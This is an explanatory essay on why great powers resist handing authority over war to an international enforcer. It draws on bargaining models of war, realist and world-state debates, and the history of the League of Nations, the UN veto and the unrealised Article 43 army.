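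The source of the new strength also matters. In work discussed by Political Violence at a Glance, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most shifts large and fast enough to threaten peace come from deliberate military investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme, rather than from economic growth. If rivals can see the investment, they can threaten to attack unless it stops, and the threat alone may stop it. But if they can't tell whether a state is making such an investment, they may attack one that isn't. On this view, an outside body that could reliably detect such programmes would remove some of the reasons for preventive war even if it had no power to freeze anything.

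The table leaves out one reason for rising powers to like a freeze, which is that deterring an attack costs money every year. Suppose each state must spend 15 a year on arms to keep the other from attacking. A peaceful 70/30 split is then worth only 55 to A and 15 to B, while war is worth 60 to A and 20 to B if the winner can stop arming afterwards, so both would prefer to fight.

Powell treats the expense of deterrence as a separate cause of war and cites a letter that President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953. Eisenhower worried that paying to deter the Soviet Union year after year would eventually push the United States into either war or dictatorship, though he didn't start that war. An enforcer that made the spending unnecessary would save each side 15 a year, and even a rising state might accept a smaller share in return.

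### The option of acting without the Security Council

A permanent member of the UN Security Council that wants to use force usually needs the other permanent members not to veto it, but it can also threaten to act without them. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) models bargaining between a superpower that has this option and other states with vetoes and different aims.

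A hypothetical example shows how the option of acting alone changes the result. On a scale from 0 to 100, 0 is doing nothing about a crisis and 100 is the full intervention that the superpower wants. Another permanent member prefers 0 and can veto anything more. If the superpower can't act alone, the Council does nothing. If it can carry out the full intervention alone, but with extra political and military burdens equal to 30 points, acting alone is worth 70 to it. It will then accept any Council resolution worth more than 70. The other member would rather approve something short of 100 than see the full intervention go ahead anyway, so they can agree on, say, 85.

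In Voeten's model, the superpower's ability to act outside the Council lets it get agreements that would otherwise be vetoed, though it usually has to settle for less than it wanted. Like A in Fearon's model, it gains from having the option without using it.

The made-up example also illustrates how much a great power could lose. A ban on acting alone moves the outcome from 85 to 0, because the veto remains and protects the status quo, so the member that liked things as they were gets everything it wanted. A great power that often wants to change the status quo would lose far more from such a ban than one that mostly wants to preserve it.

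Bargaining can fail when the other members don't know whether the superpower would really act alone. If a member thinks the threat is a bluff, it vetoes, and the superpower may then intervene by itself, which both wanted to avoid. Voeten offers his model partly to help explain why the Council failed to agree on Kosovo before NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. A bluff can also succeed. If acting alone would cost the superpower 120, it would never do so, but a worried opponent might still approve a resolution. Voeten finds that uncertainty sometimes leads to joint action that the superpower would not have started without the Council's approval.

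Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* offers another explanation for why powerful states that could act alone go to the Council. It argues that they do so to inform foreign leaders and publics about their intentions, since these audiences are more likely to support a state if a body with varied members agrees. Both explanations can be true. Going to the Council reveals more about a state's intentions if the state could have avoided it, so a permanent ban on acting alone might also reduce the value of the signal.

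### Stakes that states can't divide

Some disputes are over things that are hard to divide. Two claimants can't both be king of Spain, and a government that regards a city as sacred may refuse to discuss sharing it. If the only possible splits of the 100 were 100/0 and 0/100, Fearon's bargaining range might not contain any available deal.

Fearon doubts that many disputes are over issues that are indivisible by nature. States can add money or other issues to the bargain, and they have often traded land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. A lottery can also settle who gets something that can't be divided, and Mafia families have reportedly used one to allocate construction contracts. Fearon thinks domestic politics is more often the obstacle when governments call an issue indivisible.

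Powell argues that even if A and B are fighting over a single indivisible object, they could draw lots with a 0.7 chance for A, which would be worth 70 to A and 30 to B. Both would prefer that to war. But the loser could still fight, so an indivisible stake creates a commitment problem. An enforcer could in principle solve it by making the draw binding.

The mathematics is right, but it is hard to picture any Chinese government accepting a lottery over Taiwan. A leader who lost the draw would have to explain the loss at home, and the public would probably not accept expected value as a justification. For stakes like these, the model probably understates what a great power thinks it would lose.

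### What each side knows

The example also assumes that both states know the odds. If A thinks its chance of winning is 0.7 while B thinks its own chance is 0.6, A will want at least 60 and B at least 50, so no split can satisfy both.

Fearon argues that simple disagreement about who would win is not enough to explain a war between rational states, because they could share what they know. But each state has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain of beating Japan, while Japan's chief of staff estimated an even chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own untested army. It couldn't announce this, because Russia would not have believed it, and explaining the plan would have made it less likely to work.

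Private information can lead a state to reject a freeze. Suppose an enforcer sets the split at 70/30 because everyone thinks A's chance of winning is 0.7, but A secretly knows it is 0.9. War is worth 80 to A and the freeze only 70, so A refuses. A state that knows it is weaker than it looks will be eager to sign. Other governments might therefore treat eagerness as evidence of weakness, which gives even a willing state a reason to hold out.

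Scholars disagree about how much of the history of war this kind of uncertainty explains. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, which leaves the outbreak of any particular war partly to chance. Powell thinks theorists have relied too much on private information. Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew more confident about his aims, so uncertainty about them was not why it went to war in 1939. That looks more like a commitment problem, which better information would not have fixed.

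### Leaders who don't pay for war

A president can start a war without fighting in it. Fearon leaves this out of his model, though he thinks it is very important in practice. Powell includes a version in which one political group runs the state and decides whether to fight.

Suppose this group keeps 80% of whatever A gets if it stays in office and 20% if it loses office. It has an even chance of staying in office in peacetime and a 90% chance after winning a war. Suppose also that war destroys 20 of the 100 and the winner takes the remaining 80. A peaceful 70/30 split is worth 35 to the group, while war is worth about 41, even though the country as a whole would get 70 in peace and expects only 56 from war. B would concede at most 76, which would be worth 38 to the group, so no deal is better than war for both B and A's rulers.

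An enforcer that imposed a 70/30 split would leave A's people better off and its rulers worse off, and the rulers decide whether to sign. Governments may therefore value the option of force partly for reasons that have little to do with their countries' interests, and offering the country better terms would not change their minds.

### Nuclear weapons

All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would do far more than 10 in damage to each side. If the damage to each were 100, war would be worth −30 to A and −70 to B, and both would prefer any peaceful split, including a frozen 50/50. A could still lose whatever it had hoped to gain by making threats, but those threats are less believable when carrying them out would be a disaster for both sides. *The puzzle of war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists nuclear deterrence among the reasons large wars between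 states have become rarer, though still possible.

Nuclear powers might give up little by agreeing not to fight one another. But a general ban would also cover their wars against countries without nuclear weapons, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine or the American attacks on Iran, where the expected losses were much lower. The original figures are a better guide to those disputes, and a strong state would lose more by giving up force in them.

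Nuclear weapons also make waiting safer for a rising power. If its rivals can't destroy its arsenal, it has little reason to fear a preventive attack, so it can expect something closer to the 925 in the table than the 600. Eisenhower considered preventive war before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. If a new technology made such arsenals vulnerable again, waiting would be riskier and rising powers would have more reason to accept an enforcer, provided they learned of the danger before their rivals acted on it.

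## Why states do not trust an enforcer with their survival

In the bargaining examples, the enforcer always worked. A government deciding whether to sign also has to consider what would happen to its country if the enforcer failed or turned against it.

### Self-help

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, begin with the fact that no government stands above states. Kenneth Waltz called the result a self-help system in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Mearsheimer argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that every state has some ability to hurt the others, and none can be sure what the others intend, since even a friendly government can change its mind. No higher authority will rescue a state that guesses wrong. A state that wants to survive must therefore be able to defend itself.

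Collective security is supposed to remove this need, but Mearsheimer lists nine things that would have to go right. Among them, members must be able to tell the aggressor from the victim, and they must act even against their friends. He finds it hard to imagine the United States fighting Britain or Israel, whatever other countries thought of their conduct. Each member will also be tempted to leave the fighting to others. Help must also arrive in time, but the United States needed more than six months to assemble the coalition that freed Kuwait, which Iraq had overrun within days.

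The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, faced six serious tests in the 1930s, from Japan's invasion of Manchuria to the Soviet invasion of Finland. By Mearsheimer's count it failed all six. A count like this is somewhat unfair to enforcers because it omits the attacks they deterred, but governments can't see those successes either.

Most countries nevertheless rely on others. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and Iceland has no standing army. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that conquest often eliminated states before 1945 but has rarely done so since. Even countries with good armies look for protectors. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, although Mearsheimer had thought it unlikely to expand eastward in any meaningful way. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out for decades, joined after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

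Realists can correctly reply that these countries joined an alliance led by the United States, which still relies on itself. But this means self-help describes only states that have a good alternative to trusting someone else.

### How reliable an enforcer would have to be

In the bargaining model, a 70/30 split gave states A and B each 10 more than war would. Both could disarm and have an enforcer protect the split, but a disarmed state gets nothing if the enforcer fails. If the enforcer works with probability *r*, A can expect 70*r* from disarming, compared with 60 from relying on its own force. A therefore gains from disarming only if *r* is above 60/70, or about 86%. B can expect 30*r*, compared with 20, so it gains only if *r* is above about 67%.

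The enforcer saves each state the 10 that war would cost, but A risks 60 for that saving and B risks only 20. If a state's share of the 100 matches its chance *p* of winning a war, the enforcer's reliability must exceed 1 − 10/(100*p*) for the state to prefer it to war. A state with a 90% chance of winning therefore needs about 89% reliability. A state with a 10% chance would gain nothing from war, so any enforcer that sometimes works is an improvement. This explains Costa Rica's lack of an army better than self-help does.

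The example leaves out several things that could move the threshold a long way:

| Situation | Reliability A needs | Reliability B needs |
|---|---|---|
| A failed enforcer leaves each state with nothing | 86% | 67% |
| Each state keeps enough forces to get half its war value if the enforcer fails | 75% | 50% |
| A failed enforcer costs each state a further 100 | 94% | 92% |
| Without an enforcer, the 70/30 split holds, with a 2% chance of nuclear war | 97% | 93% |

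The nuclear case matters most for the five permanent members. In the earlier nuclear example, war was worth −30 to A and −70 to B. With a 10% chance of such a war, relying on deterrence is worth 60 to A and 20 to B, which gives the original thresholds of 86% and 67%. If the chance is 2%, deterrence is worth 68 to A and 28 to B, so an enforcer has to be much more reliable to beat it. Leaders who think deterrence is safe will therefore reject an enforcer that leaders who fear an accidental war would accept.

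These figures treat reliability as a one-time chance, but an enforcer would have to work every year. Suppose the split is worth 70 to A every year, failure is permanent, and both states discount the future as they did in the earlier example. A then needs the annual chance of failure to be below about 1.6%, while B can tolerate 4.8%.

Nobody could measure a new enforcer's reliability before trusting it, even if the enforcer were a highly capable AI. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, points out a similar gap in Thomas Hobbes's argument for government. Once a government exists, people have good reason to obey it, but people who don't trust each other may never create one.

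### Capture

An enforcer that could stop a great power from attacking could also coerce it. A government that signs today therefore has to worry about who will control the enforcer in thirty years. If its rivals gained control, it would face both them and a force that it had helped to build and could no longer match, and it could lose more than the territory in dispute.

The philosopher Immanuel Kant had a related worry about a single world monarchy, which he expected to become a "soulless despotism", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). When one state among many becomes tyrannical, other states can intervene or its people can flee. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) explains that neither may be possible under a tyrannical world government. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also opposes a global state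 because its authority would be almost impossible to escape.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney replies that governments often justify repression by pointing to foreign threats, which a world government would not have. This is some comfort to citizens, but a great power mainly fears that its rivals would use the enforcer against it, and they would not need a foreign threat to do that.

Russia thinks something like this happened in Libya. In March 2011 it abstained when the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians there. NATO and its partners then bombed government forces until rebels overthrew and killed Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. When Russia vetoed a resolution on Syria that October, its ambassador cited Libya. NATO governments maintained that they had kept to their mandate. Whether or not they had, the states doing the bombing decided how to interpret the resolution.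 Russia could not withdraw its consent, because ending the authorisation would have required a new resolution, which other permanent members could veto.

The usual safeguard is to divide control, for instance by requiring several governments to agree before the enforcer acts. Suppose each government decides independently, with a 95% chance of agreeing when action is justified and a 5% chance when it isn't. If two governments must agree, the enforcer acts in 90% of justified cases and in one out of 400 unjustified ones. If three must agree, it acts in just under 86% of justified cases, almost exactly the reliability A needed in the first example. With five, the number of permanent members of the UN Security Council, the figure is 77%.

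Real keyholders would not decide independently, since allies tend to agree with each other. Adding an ally would therefore reduce reliability less than adding an independent keyholder, but it would also do less to prevent misuse. Adding rivals gives better protection against capture, but rivals are more likely to block justified action. A veto is the surest safeguard against an enforcer that follows the rules, but it would exempt its holder from enforcement, just as the Security Council's veto does now.

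### Disarming and rearming

Tanks and trained officers take years to replace. If a state gave up its forces and the enforcer then failed, a rival that had cheated or rearmed first could win before the victim was ready. Mearsheimer borrows the phrase "special peril of defection" for this danger. The danger is less serious in trade, where a cheated country can usually retaliate later.

The United States Army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers in 1939. The country introduced conscription in September 1940 and landed troops in North Africa more than two years later. Two oceans and the resistance of Britain and the Soviet Union gave it time to build up its forces. A country with a hostile neighbour might have only weeks.

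Ukraine's experience has made the fear more vivid. In 1994 it agreed to give up about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads that the Soviet Union had left on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain assured it that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moscow had kept operational control of the warheads and Ukraine might not have been able to use them. But Ukraine could not get them back, and the three governments had not promised military help.

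But an enforcer doesn't require complete disarmament. States could reduce their forces in stages while checking whether the enforcer worked, and keep enough weapons and factories to recover if it failed. Wendt imagines that even a world state could leave national armies in place and subcontract enforcement to them, roughly as NATO does. If keeping some forces let A still get 30 after a failure, A would need the enforcer to be 75% reliable instead of 86%, as the second row of the table shows.

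But an army that can resist a failed enforcer can also resist a legitimate one. If a state keeps enough forces to defend itself against everyone, the enforcer can't stop it from attacking another. Wendt himself thinks that a voluntary collective security system is unstable partly because a member could leave and rearm for aggression. Germany did both in the 1930s. The Treaty of Versailles had limited its army to 100,000 men, but Hitler took Germany out of the League of Nations in 1933 and had an army of millions by 1939.

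The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1962 that even total disarmament could not remove the ability to rearm, so peace would depend on whether the first state to start rearming could win. Equal disarmament is therefore not necessarily safe. It would be safer if rearmament were slow and easy to see, because other states would have time to catch up or intervene.

### Domestic law

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. A president alone therefore can't promise that American troops will fight whenever an international body decides they should. Mearsheimer expects democracies in particular to guard their freedom to debate each war, because few countries want to commit in advance to heavy losses in a conflict that doesn't directly concern them.

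Under a compromise in the UN Participation Act of 1945, Congress would decide once what forces to commit to the Security Council instead of voting on every war. The president could negotiate an agreement to make specified forces available, but Congress had to approve it. He could then send those forces at the Council's request without asking Congress again, although the Act gave him no authority to send any others. The United States never concluded such an agreement, so the compromise has not been tested.

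American law has restrained presidents less than these rules suggest. In June 1950, after the Council called on members to help South Korea, President Truman sent troops to fight North Korea without a vote in Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a treaty does not authorise a president to send troops into combat unless Congress passes a law specifically authorising their use. Later presidents have also used force without Congress's approval.

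These rules also mainly concern sending troops to war. A promise not to attack anyone leaves Congress free to decide whether to fight for others, and the Senate approved the UN Charter, with its ban on force, by 89 votes to 2. Accepting an enforcer with its own forces would raise other constitutional questions, but it would not require Congress to send Americans into battle. The harder problem is that Congress can later pass a law that overrides a treaty in domestic law, so no president can guarantee that the country will keep its word.

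Other countries have made different choices. The French constitution accepts limits on sovereignty that are necessary for peace, provided other states accept them too. Germany's lets the country limit its sovereignty by joining a system of collective security. By contrast, Russia amended its constitution in 2020 to reject decisions of international bodies that conflict with it. Domestic law can make a commitment slow and politically difficult, but governments that wanted one badly enough have changed the law.

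### Promises to allies

The United States has promised to help defend NATO's members, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia, among others. If it needed an enforcer's permission to fight, its allies might stop believing these promises and look for other protection, including by arming themselves. South Korea, for example, began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, as the United States was withdrawing some of its troops from the country, and stopped under American pressure.

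Part of this argument is wrong, because Article 51 of the UN Charter allows collective self-defence. An enforcer that stopped only unlawful attacks would leave the United States free to defend Japan. States would disagree mainly about unclear cases and threats. For example, the United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first to defend an ally, and an enforcer that prohibited first use would weaken that threat.

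Allies might also need the American promise less. If an enforcer reliably protected Japan, Japan would be at least as safe as before. The American promise it would give up is not certain. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary" after an attack on another, and Japan's treaty with the United States leaves each country to act under its own constitutional procedures. An ally that doubts its protector might accept an enforcer that the protector refuses. The United States would then lose the bases and influence it gains by protecting other countries. That loss may matter a good deal to the American government, but it has little to do with whether those countries are safe.

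### Why strong states sometimes bind themselves

Leading states sometimes accept limits despite the many reasons to refuse. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry explains this as strategic restraint. A state that has just won a major war could dominate the others, but coercion is expensive and the state's lead will not last. It therefore accepts some rules and gives weaker states a voice in decisions. They cooperate in return, and the rules may still serve the leading state after its power declines. Ikenberry sees limited restraint of this kind in British policy after 1815 and much more in American policy after 1945.

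In a reply to Mearsheimer, the political scientist John Ruggie argues that American policymakers wanted more than a favourable balance of power after the Second World War. They had definite aims for institutions such as the UN and NATO, and pursued those aims over the objections of realists. Mearsheimer regards NATO as basically an American tool for managing power, and thinks the balance between the superpowers, rather than the alliance itself, kept Europe stable.

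Mearsheimer thinks policymakers believe in institutions despite having little evidence that they work. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, find this claim hard to reconcile with realism's view of states as calculating, because it would be strange for calculating governments to invest so heavily in organisations that achieve little.

Ikenberry's theory is compatible with states refusing an enforcer, because the United States bound itself much less on force than on trade and money. It consulted its allies and gave them influence, but it kept its veto and in 2003 invaded Iraq despite French and German opposition. His theory suggests that a strong state might bind itself further when it expects to decline and other states will give it something valuable in return.

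In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal use the term "sovereignty costs" for what a state gives up when it accepts a binding commitment. A state may only have to accept a result it dislikes in one case. It loses more if it gives up authority over a whole class of decisions, and more still if outsiders can interfere in its relations with its own citizens or territory. Delegation raises sovereignty costs because a government can't foresee everything an outside judge or enforcer will decide. They expect these costs to be especially high in national security.

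States can lower these sovereignty costs by using vague language, adding escape clauses or delegating less, as the great powers did by keeping the veto. The idea's weakness is that it can explain almost any refusal after the fact. To predict a refusal, someone would have to estimate the costs before the state decided.

### The argument over a world state

A world state would combine a rule against force with a judge and an enforcer. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent congress of European rulers that would settle their disputes and jointly attack any member that defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan would last forever if Europe tried it for a single day. But he did not expect rulers to agree to it, and he feared that the revolution needed to impose it might do more harm than it prevented.

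Hobbes gave rulers a reason to refuse an enforcer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people without a government are miserable, but that people whose governments answer to no higher authority are much less miserable, because each state still protects its subjects' work at home. Nuclear weapons weakened this argument by making it possible to destroy a state in a single attack.

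*World Government*, an article in the March 1948 *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, argued that a world war was inevitable unless the United States soon led the way in turning the UN into a limited world government. Neither the world government nor the war came about. The danger may have been real, but the outcome counts against the claim that only a world government could prevent such a war.

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr answered proposals like this in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). Their supporters thought that people could create a world community by agreeing on a constitution. Niebuhr replied that a government's authority comes mainly from a community that already exists, and that police can't hold together a society that is falling apart. He argued that fear of nuclear war would not be enough to create such a community, because people had often united against a common enemy,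 but he knew of no case where they had formed a community out of fear of each other. Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal* recounts that Niebuhr also noticed how much American enthusiasm for world government was openly directed against Russia.

According to Moore's (2020) *Niebuhr on the UN, Globalization, and the Potential for National Transcendence*, Niebuhr strongly supported the UN and considered the veto useful because it let the great powers cooperate where they agreed and blocked action where they didn't. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* recounts that around 1960, Niebuhr and the realist Hans Morgenthau concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but they had no idea how to get the United States and the Soviet Union to accept one.

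History partly supports Niebuhr's critics. Many states have united groups that had fought each other and had little in common, and few people in 1940 would have predicted a union of France and Germany. An enforcer with a single task would also need less community behind it than a government that taxes people and runs schools. But it would still have to order a powerful country to give up a war that its people supported, and a lack of common loyalty would matter most then.

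Wendt argues that a world state will come anyway, and guesses that it will take another 100 to 200 years. He defines it as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, which could leave culture, economic policy and local politics to existing states. He expects it because competition between states makes weapons more destructive, and because people and groups want recognition, meaning that others accept that they have rights and don't feel free to kill them. As long as states keep the right to go to war, recognition depends on those states' goodwill. Wendt therefore expects people to keep pressing for recognition they can enforce, first through collective security and eventually through a world state.

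Wendt admits that great powers are probably the greatest obstacle. In a student newspaper report on a talk, Selke quotes him as saying that superpowers will find the theory hardest to accept because they "have the most to lose". Wendt's 2003 article answers that their privileges will become harder to defend, because small states and terrorist groups will acquire more dangerous weapons and weaker states may unite to form new great powers. Wendt argues that a rational great power should eventually prefer binding rules to a growing list of threats.

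Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to the word "inevitable". Wendt is a leading constructivist, meaning he holds that the ideas and choices of states shape international politics. Shannon thinks Wendt abandons that position when he claims to know where those choices must lead.

Wendt also acknowledges a problem raised by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Because a nuclear attacker can expect to be destroyed in return, states are less desperate than the people in Hobbes's story and may prefer a nuclear standoff to giving up sovereignty. Great powers can also respond to the threats Wendt describes without giving up sovereignty. After North Korea, one of his examples, tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, the United States responded with sanctions and deterrence. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites when it feared that Iran would build a nuclear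 weapon.

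## The veto, the UN army that was never formed, and courts that judge wars

After each world war, the winners set up an organisation meant to prevent the next one, by force if necessary. So great powers have twice had to decide how much authority over war to hand to somebody else, and their officials left a good record of their reasons.

### The League and Article 10

In Article 10 of the League of Nations Covenant, members promised to preserve one another's territory and independence against outside attack. If a member went to war without first trying arbitration or the League's Council, Article 16 required the others to cut off all trade and finance with it at once. But the Council could only recommend what military forces each member should contribute. In 1921 the League's Assembly weakened the economic duty too, by resolving that each member would decide for itself whether another had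 broken the Covenant.

The League therefore had a rule against aggression, a weak judge and hardly any enforcer, but this was still too much for the US Senate. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of its Foreign Relations Committee, proposed a reservation to Article 10 under which the United States would have no obligation to defend another country's territory or independence unless Congress agreed "in any particular case". President Woodrow Wilson considered Article 10 the heart of the Covenant and told Democratic senators to reject the reservation. But he had also told Lodge's committee that the article imposed only a moral obligation, so it is unclear what he thought the reservation would take away.

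On 19 November 1919 the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the Covenant, by 55 votes to 39 with Lodge's reservations and by 53 to 38 without them. On 19 March 1920 it voted 49 to 35 for the treaty with reservations, seven votes short of the required two-thirds. The United States never joined the League.

Only about sixteen senators opposed the League on any terms. Most of the others would have joined if Congress could decide case by case whether to go to war. Some League members also wanted to make that decision for themselves. Canada spent years trying to remove or weaken Article 10, and in 1923 only Persia voted against a resolution that let each country's authorities decide how much force to use to honour the article.

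### Why Washington and Moscow both wanted a veto

The governments that planned the United Nations wanted it to have more power than the League, but the strongest of them did not want it used against themselves. *The Origins of the Soviet-American Conflict Over United Nations Peacekeeping* (Geib, 1974) recounts that Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, told leading senators that the United States had proposed the veto for its own benefit. Hull also believed that the American public would not support the organisation without it. In December 1944 the State Department warned that giving up great-power unanimity would give isolationists a powerful argument, a reasonable fear after the Senate had rejected League membership in 1920.

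Stalin had other reasons. Western powers had sent troops into Russia after the revolution of 1917, and he expected a large majority of the new organisation's members to be friendlier to Washington than to Moscow. He was right about the majority, which Geib, citing the political scientist John Stoessinger, describes as the American "hidden veto". Because the United States could usually outvote its opponents, it rarely needed a formal veto, which helps explain why it was more relaxed about limiting the veto.

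At the Dumbarton Oaks conference of 1944, the Soviet Union insisted that great powers be able to vote on everything, including their own disputes. The United States and Britain wanted a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council was only recommending a peaceful settlement. Stalin accepted this rule at Yalta in February 1945, and it became the abstention clause that Norway tried to invoke against Russia in 2022. Neither side proposed that permanent members give up their veto over the use of force against themselves.

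At the San Francisco conference that spring, Soviet delegates argued that the veto should also cover whether the Council could discuss a dispute. The Americans said they would never accept such a charter, and Stalin gave way. Smaller countries were still worried. A conference subcommittee sent the four sponsoring governments a list of questions about the voting rules, according to Papers Past's *Voting Procedure*, a newspaper report from San Francisco.

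The sponsors (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) answered in a joint statement on 7 June 1945. They conceded that no single member could prevent discussion. But they wanted a veto over investigations and recommendations as well as over force, because even an investigation or a recommendation could start a "chain of events" that ended with the Council having to enforce its decisions. The permanent members would bear most of the burden of enforcement, and the sponsors said these members could not be expected to act on a decision they had not agreed to. The statement also applied the veto to decisions about whether a matter was procedural. France endorsed this position.

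The argument about burdens justifies much less than a veto. It would be odd to let seven other members commit the American or Soviet army to a war, which is a good reason to let a great power stay out of a war it opposes. But a veto also lets that power stop everyone else from acting.

Australia proposed removing the veto from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. During the argument, Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation tore up a draft of the Charter and told the delegates that they would be doing the same if they killed the veto. Most of them preferred a flawed organisation that included the great powers to one that did not.

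The South African leader Jan Smuts, who advised Winston Churchill, had made the best case for compromise the year before. In a message that Geib quotes, he argued that the veto would at worst stop the organisation from doing something wise, and would also prevent Russia from taking any course that Britain and the United States opposed. The second claim was wrong, because a British or American veto can stop the Security Council from supporting Russia, but Russia can still act without that support.

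### The army that Article 43 promised

Delegates at San Francisco took the idea of a UN army seriously. *The Expected Combat Role of the United Nations Military Forces* (Del Valle, 2021) quotes Luxembourg's foreign minister, who said the League had been stillborn because it had neither shield nor sword. Article 43 of the Charter committed every member to make forces, assistance and rights of passage available to the Security Council. The Council was to negotiate special agreements "as soon as possible" to settle how many troops each country would provide and where they would be stationed.

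The Council gave the planning to its Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives. On 30 April 1947 the committee submitted a report with 41 articles. By Del Valle's count, the Council reached agreement on 25 of them. The United Nations' *Article 43* reprints the whole text and notes who accepted what.

The agreed articles would have had the Council borrow contingents from national armies. Each contingent would stay under its own country's exclusive command until the Council called on it. It would then come under the Council's control, with the Military Staff Committee providing strategic direction. But it would keep its own commander and military discipline, and the commander could communicate directly with his government "on all matters", so a government that disliked how a campaign was going could have told him during the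 fighting.

The five members disagreed about most of what would have given the Council an army it could rely on:

| Question | Soviet position | Position of the United States, Britain and China |
|---|---|---|
| What the five should contribute | Forces of equal strength and composition, unless the Council allowed an exception | Contributions comparable overall, with different mixes of land, sea and air forces |
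| Where forces should wait | Inside each contributor's own borders, apart from occupied enemy territory | Anywhere the contributor had a legal right to be |
| When they should go home | Within 30 to 90 days of finishing, unless the Council decided otherwise | As soon as possible, at times the Council would set |
| What other help members should promise | Assistance and rights of passage, with no mention of bases | A general guarantee of passage and the use of available bases |

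France sided with the last group on contributions and withdrawal but had its own wording on location and bases.

Equal contributions would have removed the main American advantage. If each of the five had to provide the same kinds of forces, the member with the smallest navy would have limited how many ships the others could send. Comparable contributions, by contrast, would have let the United States provide long-range aircraft and carriers while the Soviet Union provided infantry, so Stalin would have faced a UN force whose most mobile parts were American.

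The withdrawal clauses affected who could use the veto once an operation had started. Under the Western text, troops would go home when the Council set a date, so a permanent member that wanted them to stay could veto the date. The Soviet text would have sent them home automatically unless the Council extended their stay, and a permanent member that wanted them out could veto the extension. The Council's 2011 authorisation for Libya had no automatic end.

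China and France also wanted an article that would let members take their forces back for self-defence or in a national emergency. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not accept it.

The proposed force sizes also differed widely. In June 1947 American officers suggested 20 divisions, 3,800 warplanes, three battleships and six carriers for the whole force, according to The Harvard Crimson's *House Passes Legislation Enabling Hawaii To Form Constitution, Become the 49th State*. France proposed 16 divisions, the Soviet Union 12 and Britain between 8 and 12, each with roughly 1,200 aircraft. China's estimate was close to Britain's. The Soviet plan had no battleships or carriers.

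The United States wanted the biggest force, but its army wanted to contribute as little as it decently could. In September 1947 General Matthew Ridgway, who represented the army on the committee, sent a secret memorandum to Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff. *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces* (Ridgway, 1947) recommended a ground contribution of one corps of two divisions, or 50,000 to 60,000 men. Ridgway considered this the smallest unit that matched American prestige and could fight for long by itself.

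Ridgway worried that a single division might end up under a foreign commander. If that commander were Russian, he expected a "brutal disregard for the value of American lives". Public opinion at home might then force the Americans to withdraw, and the operation could collapse. He also pointed out that once the Council had called on the force, the United States could not use it elsewhere, even if its national interests required it, and would have to "write it off" from its available strength. Because he was not writing for the public, this is good evidence that the country pressing hardest for a UN force regarded its own share as troops it would lose.

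The Security Council went through the report in June and July 1947 and provisionally adopted the articles that the committee had agreed on, but it could not agree on the contributions of the five permanent members. It last discussed the report on 15 July. In *Letter Dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman*, the committee's Soviet chairman, Vasiliev (1948), told the Council that the committee could make no further progress until the Council settled the disagreements. The Council never settled them, although the committee still meets every two weeks.

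Del Valle accepts the usual explanation, the Cold War, which does account for the deadlock of 1947. But in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to begin negotiating Article 43 agreements, and Del Valle notes that it did not take up the suggestion. Smaller proposals have also failed. In 1948 Trygve Lie, the first secretary-general, asked for a UN guard of 800 men and got an unarmed field service instead. In an article for the Oxford Research Group, Annie Herro attributes the repeated failures to objections of principle, practical problems and the lack of an international campaign strong enough to create political will.

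Even a complete agreement would not have produced an enforcer against the great powers. Belgium, Brazil and China complained in 1947 that the report had no provision for aggression by a permanent member. The veto would have prevented the Council from using the force against a permanent member, and Geib finds that all the major powers rejected a force independent of the veto. The force would also have been too small. Western estimates at the time put the Soviet army at about 175 divisions, nearly nine times the number in the most ambitious proposal for the UN.

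### Coalitions and peacekeepers

The Council had no army of its own, so it came to rely on whichever states were willing to fight. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because Taiwan's government still held China's seat. With no Soviet delegate there to cast a veto, the Council recommended that states help South Korea and asked the United States to appoint a commander. Sixteen countries sent combat troops. The force fought under the UN flag, but its commander, Douglas MacArthur, took his orders from Washington. The Soviet Union returned that August and did not repeat the boycott.

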